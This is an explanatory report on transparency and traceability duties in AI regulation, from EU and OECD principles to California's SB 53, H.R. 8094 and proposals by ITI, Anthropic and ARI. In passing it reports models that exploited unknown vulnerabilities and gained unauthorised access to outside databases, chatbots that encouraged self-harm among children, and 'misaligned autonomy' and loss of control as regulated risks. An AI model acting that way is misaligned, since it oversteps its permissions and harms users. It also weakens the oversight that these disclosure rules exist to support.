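# Transparency and traceability in AI regulation, and the disclosures that experts and industry recommend

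## What transparency and traceability mean, and why regulators start with them

Transparency and traceability are common principles in AI regulation and in the ethical guidelines that preceded it. Transparency means making information about an AI system, its development and its use available to those who need it. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through records to the data, model version, decisions and people that produced it. Legislators in the European Union and in American states such as California have written duties for AI companies based on one or both principles.

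Transparency and traceability are easy to confuse with two related terms, explainability and disclosure. Explainability is the ability to say why a system gave a particular output, in terms a person can follow. A disclosure is a notice or document that gives specified information to a named audience, which may be the public, a regulator, a business customer or an affected person. Transparency is the general condition that disclosures bring about.

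Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights so that the output comes closer to what its makers want. No engineer writes down the resulting rule, which is spread across the weights. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, and lawmakers use it as a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. The developer (called the "provider" in European law) makes a model or system, and the deployer puts it to use. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer. OpenAI, which trains models and also runs ChatGPT, is both.

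### One case, four terms

Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, describes a medical case that shows how the four terms differ. Researchers built a machine-learning system to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and its models rated patients with a history of asthma as safer than the rest. Doctors objected that asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous. Under a hospital rule, staff automatically admitted pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where closer monitoring and more aggressive treatment improved their chances. The models' training data showed only that these patients did well.

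Suppose a hospital bought such a system and used its scores to decide whom to send home. The hospital would be practising transparency if it told patients that software had scored them, and so would the developer if it told the hospital which patient records the model had learned from. Both notices are disclosures. An explanation of one patient's score might give asthma as the reason for the low risk. That would describe the model correctly, but it would be dangerous to rely on when deciding the patient's care. To find out how the model learned this, an investigator would have to trace the score to the version of the model that produced it, then to the records that version was trained on, and then to the admission rule that shaped those records. Traceability means that this path exists. A hospital could have either transparency or traceability without the other.

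Engineers define traceability more narrowly than writers on AI law and policy do. Under the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), it is the extent to which engineers can link one item in a project to another, such as a requirement to the test that checks it. In the security controls of NIST, the US standards institute, the aim is to link an action to whoever the system was acting for. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) says that law and policy writers mean the ability to reconstruct which components, settings and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time, and to link the result to design choices, data use and responsible parties. A log of what the software did would be enough for an engineer fixing a bug, but the broader definition also covers decisions people made, such as which data to use.

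### How the principles entered policy

The broader sense reached European policy through the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that the European Commission set up. The group issued a first draft of its ethics guidelines in December 2018 and, after a consultation, delivered a revised text in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019). *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) gives the publication date as 8 April 2019. One of the guidelines' seven requirements is transparency, which the group divided into traceability, explainability and communication.

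PANELFIT, a European research project on data ethics and law, explains what traceability, explainability and communication involve. For traceability, a developer documents the datasets, how the data were gathered and labelled, the algorithms and the decisions the system makes. These records are meant to help people find out why a decision was wrong and prevent further mistakes. Explainability covers the system's technical workings and the human decisions around it, including why an organisation chose to deploy it. Anyone whose life the system significantly affects should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to the listener, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher. The group conceded that a more explainable system may be less accurate. Communication means that a system must not present itself as human, and that users learn what it can do, how accurate it is and where it fails.

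Under the guidelines, other measures may be required when no explanation is possible, including "traceability, auditability and transparent communication on system capabilities" (*European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 2019). It is rarely possible to explain fully why a large model produced a given sentence, so for these systems such measures are most of what a regulator can ask for.

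Six weeks later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which arranged the same material differently. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) puts transparency and explainability together in principle 1.3 but puts traceability in paragraph 1.4(b), under "robustness, security and safety". This placement suggests that traceability is part of what makes a system safe to operate. It covers datasets, processes and decisions throughout the system's life, so that people can analyse outcomes and answer inquiries.

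That changed in May 2024, when ministers revised the text. The current version puts traceability in paragraph 1.5(b), under "accountability", which the OECD describes in a note on the text's history as the most appropriate principle for it. The wording of the duty barely changed, but organisations now keep the records in order to answer for how a system works. The revision also changed principle 1.3. Developers and deployers should now give information about a system's capabilities and limitations, and about the sources of its data, neither of which the 2019 text mentioned. But the plain-language account of factors and logic, which in 2019 was meant to let people challenge an outcome, now comes with the condition "where feasible and useful".

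A Recommendation of this kind is not legally binding, but governments are expected to do their best to follow it. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation* counts 47 jurisdictions that have endorsed the principles, including the European Union. The OECD's commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, says that transparency "carries multiple meanings". The first it lists is telling people that AI is in use, and the second is helping them understand how a system is developed and operated. It says that neither generally extends to disclosing source code.

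The EU's AI Act of 2024 returned to the expert group's arrangement, in which traceability is a component of transparency. *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the Act, reproduces Recital 27, which defines transparency as building and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". Transparency also requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of its capabilities and limits, and informing affected persons of their rights.

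This definition is not binding on its own because the adopted law places it in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The draft of June 2023 had nearly the same words in Article 4a, as one of six principles for all AI systems, as Mondaq's *The Legal Implications of Transparency Related to Artificial Intelligence* recorded at the time. The adopted text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, describes the expert group's seven principles as non-binding. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amending regulation that also postponed the dates for high-risk systems, explains that courts and authorities use recitals to interpret the articles, but that recitals alone do not bind. The enforceable duties are in the articles, which require instructions for deployers, automatic logs, notices to people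 who interact with an AI system, and documentation for general-purpose models.

*From Principles to Practice* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reads the Act differently, as resting on five principles, and lists transparency and traceability separately. In the United States, the American Bar Association's *Resolution 604* names the two together and asks developers to achieve both by documenting key decisions about the design and risk of their data, procedures and outcomes, while protecting their intellectual property.

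Where traceability is placed affects what a company owes. If it is part of transparency, a company that publishes attractive descriptions of its model but keeps no records has failed at transparency. If it belongs to accountability, the company owes the records to whoever may later question it, and most of them may never be published. The OECD's placement under accountability fits the work better. Tracing depends on an engineer having saved the right file, perhaps two years earlier, before anyone knew it would matter, which is a different job from writing a description and deciding what outsiders may see.

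### What the records have to connect

Kroll, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, explains the purpose of those files in terms of accountability, a relationship in which one party must answer to another for certain outcomes and the second party can attach consequences to the answers. Because the answers need evidence, the records must accurately reflect what happened and be preserved unaltered until somebody reviews them. It must be evident to the reviewer, and to anyone who relies on the review, that the records meet both requirements.

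*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) argues that traceability requires more than a record of how a system worked. It also requires establishing how people created the system and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. The earlier chapter distinguished between a system that follows its specification and one whose specification is right for the setting. Operating logs help establish only whether the system followed its specification. In the pneumonia case, they would have shown the model applying its weights correctly to every patient. The error was in the choice of outcome data, and only a record of that choice, and of what the people who made it knew about intensive care, could have exposed it.

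On this view, transparency is a means to accountability, and it may achieve little unless the disclosed information connects the system's behaviour to the decisions behind it. Kroll gives the example of a computer-run lottery with a transparent procedure, which is to pick one entry at random. An operator can still run correct software millions of times in private until a preferred winner comes up, then announce that run as the draw. Publishing the program would not reveal the fraud, because an auditor would still have no proof of which run was the real one.

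Kroll recommends that designers of AI systems first decide what oversight a system needs and then choose the records that make it possible, rather than record everything. Bureaucracies are similarly selective, giving reasons for their decisions at a level the recipient can use. Nobody demands a neuron-by-neuron account of a civil servant's decision, which would be meaningless even if it existed. Kroll's advice is sensible but hard to follow, because designers must choose the records before the failure that will test their choice. In the 2021 paper, Kroll compared what policy documents around the world require as traceability with the tools that engineers have, and found gaps between the two.

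Even a complete trace does not show whether an action was justified. *From Traceability to Justifiability* makes this point about software written by AI agents. Standard definitions of traceability already touch on justification, and one refers to an element's "reason for existing", but a person or an institution still has to judge whether an action was justified.

### Why lawmakers begin here

Three arguments support treating these principles as the foundation of AI regulation, and they are not equally strong.

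Developers know more about their systems than anyone else. They chose the data, ran the tests and saw the failures that never reached the public. The law also gives outsiders little access to this information. *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI* (Söderlund, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU technology law, contrasts AI with Swedish public administration, where documents are open unless a statute makes them secret. In AI governance, secrecy is generally the default because private companies develop most of the systems. Without a duty to disclose, a regulator sees what companies choose to show.

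The premise holds for how a system was made, but much less for what happens when someone uses it. In the pneumonia case, the model builders had the data but didn't have the fact that mattered, which the doctors knew. Developers also don't always know the rule their model follows. Kroll observes that when a system extracts its own rule from data, engineers and policymakers don't scrutinize that rule as they would one they had drafted, and it becomes difficult to disclose at all. The argument therefore supports disclosure by developers, and also disclosure by the hospital or bank to the company that trained the model. But the better informed a discloser is relative to its audience, the more easily it can leave something out. Kroll writes that oversight "is no oversight at all" if the reviewed party can fake compliance.

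A second argument is that without records nobody can correct errors or assign blame. Kroll opens the chapter with the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996, which supports the point about correcting errors better than the point about blame. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, a subroutine crashed trying to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format. The backup was running the same calculation and also failed. The guidance software treated the resulting bad data as a real deviation, and the rocket veered so sharply that it broke up and self-destructed. Direct losses were about $370 million. An inquiry board traced the failure to a design decision. The subroutine was useful only on the ground, but engineers had left it running after liftoff in case of a short launch delay, without analysing what might follow.

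This worked as a means of correction, and the European Space Agency changed its engineering practices considerably. It did not settle who was to blame. Programmers, designers, requirements engineers, testers and project managers could each have caught the fault, and the board spread responsibility across all of them, so no individual or team answered for the loss. Kroll's remedy is organisational: make particular leaders answerable for particular domains before anything goes wrong. Regulators who want to assign blame as well as correct faults therefore need a rule about who is responsible, because the evidence may lead to many people without establishing which of them should answer for the failure.

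The third argument concerns timing, and it best explains why legislators start with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that acting too early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while delay could leave society exposed to serious harm. Disclosure partly addresses this dilemma by producing evidence for later rules. California's law, Senate Bill 53, lets companies design their own risk management, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. A state-commissioned expert report first outlined this approach.

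Kroll reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. To make sure a machine meets a goal, engineers can either fix a rule in advance and verify that the machine obeys it, as they do with the load on a bridge, or keep records and audit the machine's conduct afterwards. Verifying in advance is preferable where possible, but it fails when the rule is very complex, needs interpretation or is in dispute, and people use AI in many such areas. A legislature may never settle what counts as a fair credit score, but it can still require a lender to keep the evidence a court would need to decide whether an applicant was treated unfairly. The parties may accept that procedure even if they disagree about fairness itself.

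The argument from timing has merit because an unnecessary reporting duty wastes staff time, whereas a mistaken ban or design rule can shut out a useful product or lock in a poor safeguard. But it depends on having time to learn. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves report that recently hypothetical risks are now documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The faster such capabilities arrive, the less useful a year of evidence-gathering is compared with a safeguard already in force. The argument also depends on somebody acting on the evidence. A disclosure law with no follow-up adds evidence but does not resolve the dilemma.

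### Seeing and controlling

The main objection to the whole approach starts from that weakness. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, argues that American AI policy has consisted largely of measures that industry favours, including transparency, and that transparency does not produce accountability on its own. It says lawmakers must draw substantive lines to bring AI within the rule of law. For example, a person who learns that a landlord uses software to screen tenants, and exactly how, is no better protected if the law permits what the software does.

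Transparency can also do harm. Söderlund reviews the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that trust seems to have declined as transparency increased, because a flood of unsorted information leaves people less certain and makes it harder to see who is accountable for what. Söderlund also discusses the political scientist Christopher Hood, who described the relationship between transparency and accountability in three ways: as Siamese twins, matching parts, and an awkward couple. The awkward couple fits a company that meets its transparency duty with thousands of pages that no one can use.

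Defenders reply that disclosure is a precondition of control, not a substitute for it. Söderlund collects several versions of this reply. The philosophers Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi hold that transparency is a condition for other ethical principles to take effect, rather than an ethical principle in itself. Ansgar Koene and colleagues argue that nobody can regulate an organisation or hold it accountable without knowing what it does. The reply also applies to the firm prohibitions that some critics want. An authority can enforce a ban on some use of AI only if it can find out who is using AI that way, and it can enforce a safety standard only if an inspector can see the test results.

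Hartzog and colleagues do not deny this, and they call transparency and the other half measures vital. The dispute is over what legislators do next, and whether passing a disclosure law makes a stricter law more likely, by supplying evidence for it, or less likely, by letting everyone feel that something has been done. Research on the effects of disclosure bears on that question, which cannot be settled just by arguing that transparency is a precondition for stricter rules.

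If the precondition reply is right and disclosure is valuable for what it enables, then a disclosure has to reach someone who can act on it. Albert Meijer, a scholar of public administration on whom Söderlund draws, distinguishes three ways openness may lead to better conduct. Citizens and the press may use the information to hold an organisation to account themselves. They may act as a fire alarm, alerting an authority that has formal powers. Or the organisation may behave better because it knows it is being watched, so that formal accountability is needed less. For AI, the fire alarm looks the most dependable, because few members of the public can judge a technical test report, but a handful of outside researchers can, and they can tell a regulator where to look.

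After comparing the EU's data protection law, Digital Services Act and AI Act, Söderlund concludes that transparency towards oversight bodies matters most, and that individuals' rights to information remain relevant but cannot achieve the EU's aims on their own. EU law now gives oversight bodies extensive access to information about AI systems. Whether they use it will depend on their budgets, commitment to enforcement and independence from political and industry pressure.

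## Deciding who must disclose, what, and to whom

A disclosure law must specify which companies it covers, what they must report and who sees the reports. Trade bodies, researchers, AI companies and members of Congress have given very different answers since 2022, largely because they had different harms in mind. For example, a notice meant to help a rejected loan applicant has little in common with a report meant to warn a government that a model can break into computer networks.

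### The main proposals

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade body for technology companies, published *Policy Principles for Enabling Transparency of AI Systems* in 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. ITI asks lawmakers to regulate particular high-risk uses of AI, meaning uses where a bad outcome could seriously affect someone's health, safety, freedom or rights. It would make the deployer alone responsible for disclosure.

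In November 2023, Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. It was one of nine such forums on AI. The bipartisan Senate roadmap that followed in May 2024 encouraged committees to consider a coherent set of public transparency requirements but did not specify which companies should meet them.

California went further. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three academic and policy leaders for advice on what to do instead. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with outsiders lacking information about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. It recommended disclosure duties, protection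 for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harms, but did not argue for or against any bill. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird summarises its main duties as publishing a framework for catastrophic risk and a report on each model's intended uses, languages and outside evaluations.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for light disclosure rules for the largest developers in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). Eleven months later, its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) added compulsory outside evaluation and government power to block a dangerous model.

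In March 2026, three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that can support many different products. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, supports the bill but wants much more. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, calls for federal safety standards, government examiners and confidential reports on how far AI has taken over AI research.

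| Proposal | Companies covered | Main subjects | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, September 2022 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Use of AI, known limits, reasons for decisions that harm someone's rights | Users and affected people, with more technical detail for regulators |
| Bommasani and colleagues, June 2025 | No fixed line; thresholds should follow from the policy's aim | Data acquisition, safety and security, testing, effects after release | Mainly the public |
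| Anthropic, July 2025 | The largest developers; sample cut-offs of about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; misaligned autonomy | The public, with redactions |
| H.R. 8094, March 2026 | Providers of a foundation model that meets any one of four tests | Training data, user data, limits, test results, computing power | The public, with sensitive items for the Federal Trade Commission only |
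| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, automated research | The public, with redactions; outside evaluators see the full reports |
| ARI, August 2026 | Developers at 10²⁶ operations or more that spend at least $100 million a year on training | Five risk areas, with separate filings on automated AI research | The public for safety frameworks; the government for research filings |

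### Developers, deployers and individual models

ITI argues that deployers should be responsible because the developer of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee every setting in which it will be used, what data customers will feed in or whom the outputs will affect. This is a good reason to require a bank, rather than its software supplier, to tell applicants that a machine scored them. But it does not justify exempting the supplier from all other disclosures, since the bank cannot report what the supplier trained the model on or which safety tests the model failed.

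The later proposals therefore concentrate on the companies that make the models. H.R. 8094 is broader, covering any company that provides "use of or services from" a qualifying model. But a covered company that builds on another covered company's model would link to the original developer's disclosures and report only its own significant changes, retraining or adaptation.

Lawmakers must also choose whether to cover particular models or the companies behind them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends covering companies because the capabilities of today's systems depend on the underlying model, the computing power available to it, and its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A developer can make an old model considerably more capable by improving its scaffolding, and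 a law that covers only new models could miss the change.

### A model just under California's line

Most of these proposals use training compute to determine which companies they cover. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, and applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run by multiplying six by the number of parameters (another word for weights) and by the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words in the training data. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes part in about four more when the training software works out how to change the weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion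 training tokens, the total is

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is 10 per cent below California's threshold, but the statute's total also includes compute used after the first training run for fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications by the developer. H.R. 8094 has a compute test with the same 10²⁶ figure and nearly the same wording.

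The developer in this example can use another 10²⁵ operations before its model reaches the threshold. Each further token of ordinary training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹), or 3 × 10¹², operations, so the model would reach the threshold after about 3.3 trillion more tokens, 11 per cent of the original training data. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations would use 0.03 per cent of the remaining operations. But if the developer releases five updates and trains each on another 700 billion tokens, together they add 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations. The fifth brings the total to about 1.005 × 10²⁶, which makes the model a frontier model even though no single update was large.

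Reinforcement learning uses up the margin faster because the model has to generate practice answers before it can learn from them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the model then trains once on each token it generates, the total rises from six operations per parameter to eight, and the margin runs out after 2.5 trillion tokens. SB 53 may cover the developer even earlier, since its definition of a frontier developer includes one that has begun training and intends to use enough compute to cross the threshold.

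Outsiders could not do this calculation reliably. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network works on each token, and the formula then counts only the active part. If 50 billion of the 500 billion parameters were active at a time, the original run would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the lower threshold of 10²⁵ in Anthropic's 2026 proposal. With all 500 billion active, the run would take nine times that threshold. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own log of every run, and the developer needs the same log to know whether the law applies to it.

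The answer can also depend on who did the training. H.R. 8094 refers to computing "used by the entity", so a second company that downloaded the finished model and spent 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning would apparently count only those operations. Neither company would have used more than 10²⁶ operations, even though the modified model would have taken more than that in total.

### What compute and revenue leave out

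Compute is easier to apply than any test of a model's abilities, because a developer can calculate it from its own records before release. Very large training runs are also expensive, so a high compute threshold excludes startups and university groups with no need for a separate exemption. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommend that lawmakers first state what a policy is for, then choose a measure to suit it.

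Compute measures an input to training, and better methods keep producing more capability from the same amount. ARI warns that models trained with less compute may eventually match today's frontier models. It recommends that a regulator revise the compute threshold on a fixed cycle and in time replace it with a definition based on capabilities. Anthropic expects the same change and proposes reviewing the threshold at least once a year. Bommasani and colleagues add that lawmakers should be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold.

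Revenue and spending tests spare small companies the cost of compliance and identify companies that can afford staff to write the reports. But a company's income is a weak indicator of how dangerous its models are, and a well-funded laboratory can train a powerful model before it sells anything. Anthropic addresses this by accepting research spending as an alternative to revenue, and ARI by counting money spent on training. Neither test would catch a small group that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model.

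A lot depends on whether a law joins its tests with "and" or "or". Anthropic and ARI each require a developer to pass both a compute test and a financial test, which keeps the list to a few rich companies. Under H.R. 8094, meeting any one of four tests is enough:

- high performance, actual or easily achieved, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, civil rights or certain other interests
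- more than 10 million monthly users
- more than 10 million monthly downloads
- more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute

The example model could fail to meet the compute test and still qualify in its first month if enough people used it. A user count suits a law about consumer harm because it measures how many people a fault could affect. It doesn't capture a model that a developer uses only inside the company, so ARI's proposal covers internal use as well.

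The performance test comes closest to measuring risk, but it is the hardest for companies to apply. The bill sets no score, so a company may not know whether it is covered. To help with this, the bill requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce it, to give companies at least 14 days' notice that they are covered before taking action. The bill also lets the FTC update the "number of monthly output instances" for the performance test, but that test contains no such number. This appears to be an error left over from an earlier draft.

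Compute is better for deciding which companies must disclose than for identifying dangerous models. A threshold that is too low makes some companies report on harmless models, while one that is too high may leave the government to learn of a dangerous model only from its effects. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford to write an unnecessary report, which favours Anthropic's combination of a low compute threshold and a high financial one over ARI's higher compute threshold. The balance would change for a law that banned or delayed models, because wrongly covering a harmless model would do far more harm.

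### Which subjects to report on

H.R. 8094 has the widest list of subjects. It would require companies to summarize their training data, disclose whether they collect and keep what users type, and state the model's intended purposes and foreseen limitations. They would also have to report test results, including the model's precautions in twelve sensitive areas. These areas range from ordinary uses, such as medical questions, lending, housing, hiring and education, to potential catastrophes, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

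The bill's purpose explains its breadth. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, is concerned about harm when people use models for health questions, loans, housing approval or law enforcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). ITI's principles also focus on individual decisions. Anthropic and ARI leave out most of these uses and concentrate on severe risks.

Anthropic's 2025 list of risks covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, along with misaligned autonomy, meaning a model that acts on its own against its makers' intentions. The 2026 list keeps biological weapons and loss of control, drops the other weapons, and adds cyberattack and automated research, both of which models had started to do well. A statute that fixed the 2025 list would have been out of date within a year, which is an argument for letting a regulator add to the list. ARI would allow that but would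 not let the regulator remove risks that Congress had written into law.

Automated research is the newest subject of recommended disclosures. In October 2026, ARI proposed that major developers disclose whether, and how extensively, they use their own AI to develop new models (PYMNTS, *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors*, 2026). DiMolfetta reported that the proposal would give the federal government a closer look at this work while a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was shaping the government's relationship with developers (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

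ARI's August blueprint had already described how such reporting could work. It borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file quarterly reports and announce important events in between. A developer would report every quarter on the automation of its research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would be based on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work. Developers could supplement but not replace these figures with their own estimates, such as how many researchers' work the AI had done.

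Each filing would also state what share of the AI's output a human had examined. If AI agents made 10,000 changes to a company's code in a quarter and engineers examined 500 of them, the company would report 5 per cent. That figure alone could mislead, because an engineer can approve a change without understanding it. ARI therefore pairs it with a test of meaningful oversight, based on whether people can intervene before the system's work takes effect and whether they have enough information and, given the work's volume and speed, enough time to assess it.

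ARI gives several reasons for treating this subject differently from other risks. Automated research could speed up progress in every dangerous area at once, faster than the government can write standards and check them. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so disclosure becomes more necessary while there is less time to arrange it. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will lead to runaway acceleration or will stall, and the companies holding the evidence that could settle the dispute have an incentive to keep it private. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs of AI accelerating its own development and predicts that this will increase competitive pressure among developers and nations.

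ARI's last reason is the most persuasive because it holds whichever side of the dispute is right. If progress stalls, Congress will be able to see that in the filings too, and can avoid creating a regulatory regime for a danger that never arrived.

### Who should see the result

ITI's most useful advice is to start with the audience, because different audiences need very different information. A user may need to know that AI is involved, why it reached a decision and how to challenge it. A researcher needs enough to test and validate a system, and an auditor needs enough to judge its safety. ITI would give users plain language and regulators technical measures, such as the frequency of different errors. It also wants the law to leave the exact contents of disclosures flexible, which would suit companies but make their disclosures hard to compare.

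Under H.R. 8094, companies would publish information on their own websites in a form consumers can read, and the FTC would host a central site with substantially similar information in a form computers can process. A researcher could then compare all covered models at once. Personal data and details that would weaken a model's security if published would go only to the FTC. Companies could redact documents for reasons of security, public safety or federal law, but would have to identify and justify each redaction briefly.

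ARI would keep most of the research filings secret. The public would see a summary of the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight, one of four categories, and an annual government report that combined the companies' figures. Developers should be franker if their filings are secret, particularly as ARI would not let the government penalise them for a truthful disclosure alone. However, journalists and independent researchers could not examine the secret filings and warn of problems.

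Under Anthropic's 2026 framework, a developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, with redactions to protect trade secrets or for security or legal reasons. An independent evaluator would read the full version and state in a published review whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagrees with the main conclusions. Anthropic says that readers of the public version should reach an overall view of the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the developer's information. This standard is more demanding than a list of headings, since a company could fill in every heading and still leave readers with the wrong impression. But only someone who has seen both versions can tell whether a report meets it, so the standard depends on the evaluator.

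### Why Anthropic changed its position

In July 2025 Anthropic described disclosure as an interim step while governments and companies worked out safety standards, which it thought could take months or years. It called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive" because model testing methods went out of date within months. Under this approach, the government's main role would be to punish companies that lied about following their own frameworks.

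By June 2026, Anthropic had concluded that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives the pace of progress as the reason. The policy's main example is Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and browser. In the wrong hands, such abilities could endanger hospitals and power grids. A year earlier, Anthropic had described catastrophic risk as a matter on which views differed.

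The law had also changed. Anthropic points out that California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards (documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and risks). These were the central demands of the 2025 proposal, so repeating them would have done little more than extend them nationally.

The new framework keeps disclosure. Companies would still write their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic suggests several ways for the government to enforce them. Under one option, an agency could act only on specified violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, an evaluator without enough time or access, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. A poor disclosure could therefore lead to restrictions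 on a developer's models, which the 2025 proposal did not include.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, since a regime it helped design may suit it better than one others wrote. But it was arguing for more regulation of its own business, and groups with no stake in its success reached a similar view. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to Senate leaders in September, arguing that voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The coalition wants the government to set the safety standards, whereas Anthropic would let each company set its own and give an agency power to intervene when the evidence looks bad.

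### The federal bills

The trade body TechNet also supports federal transparency rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that industry wants one national guideline in place of separate rules in states such as California, New York and Colorado. TechNet's director of federal policy, Liz O'Bagy, said its members support federal rules that build public trust and speed up innovation. However, a company might welcome a national standard mainly because it would replace a stricter state law.

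As introduced, H.R. 8094 lacks the clause overriding state law that industry wants, so companies would have to meet its requirements in addition to California's. Its lead sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Mike Lawler. The FTC would have a year to write the detailed rules, which would take effect 90 days later. Fully open-source models would be exempt, though the bill does not define the term. The latest action listed in LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* is the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 26 March 2026, the day it was introduced.

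The sharpest objection to the bill came from Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, who told Bloomberg Government that it seemed less about transparency than about creating "further avenues for litigation". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already face claims that they trained models on copyrighted work without permission. A public summary of training sources could help publishers and authors find evidence for such claims.

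The bill's text supports only part of this objection. It gives enforcement to the FTC and creates no right for private parties to sue. Three of its eight categories of required information concern data. The other five cover things like languages, computing power and test results, which would be little use in a copyright case, although poor results on medical questions might help someone whom a chatbot had harmed. Some additional suits are still likely, because some people would learn for the first time that they had a claim. Whether this counts against the bill depends on whether those claims are good. If a company used someone's work unlawfully, that disclosure would reveal this is a weak reason for secrecy. But defending against weak claims costs money, and nobody yet has figures for how many good or weak claims the bill would produce.

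Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, warned that companies may want a national standard but distrust the FTC's rulemaking, at a time when critics accuse the agency of politicisation. His concern is reasonable because the bill leaves much of the detail to the FTC.

A second bipartisan bill would also use the FTC, which would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford presented it on 24 September 2026 (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The bill grew out of concern about chatbots and children. In December 2025, the same senators wrote to eight companies asking for more openness about the risks. They cited reports that chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts and self-harm among children (Alabama Political Reporter, *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved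 transparency from AI companies*, 2025).

Neither bill has become law, and both compete with plans that go beyond disclosure. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would combine disclosure by frontier developers with a form of third-party audit. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were debating in September whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, counted many more ideas by early October and thought that a reported bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar was far from a deal. That month the White House and several leading companies issued a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Londono (2026),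 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path towards self-regulation.

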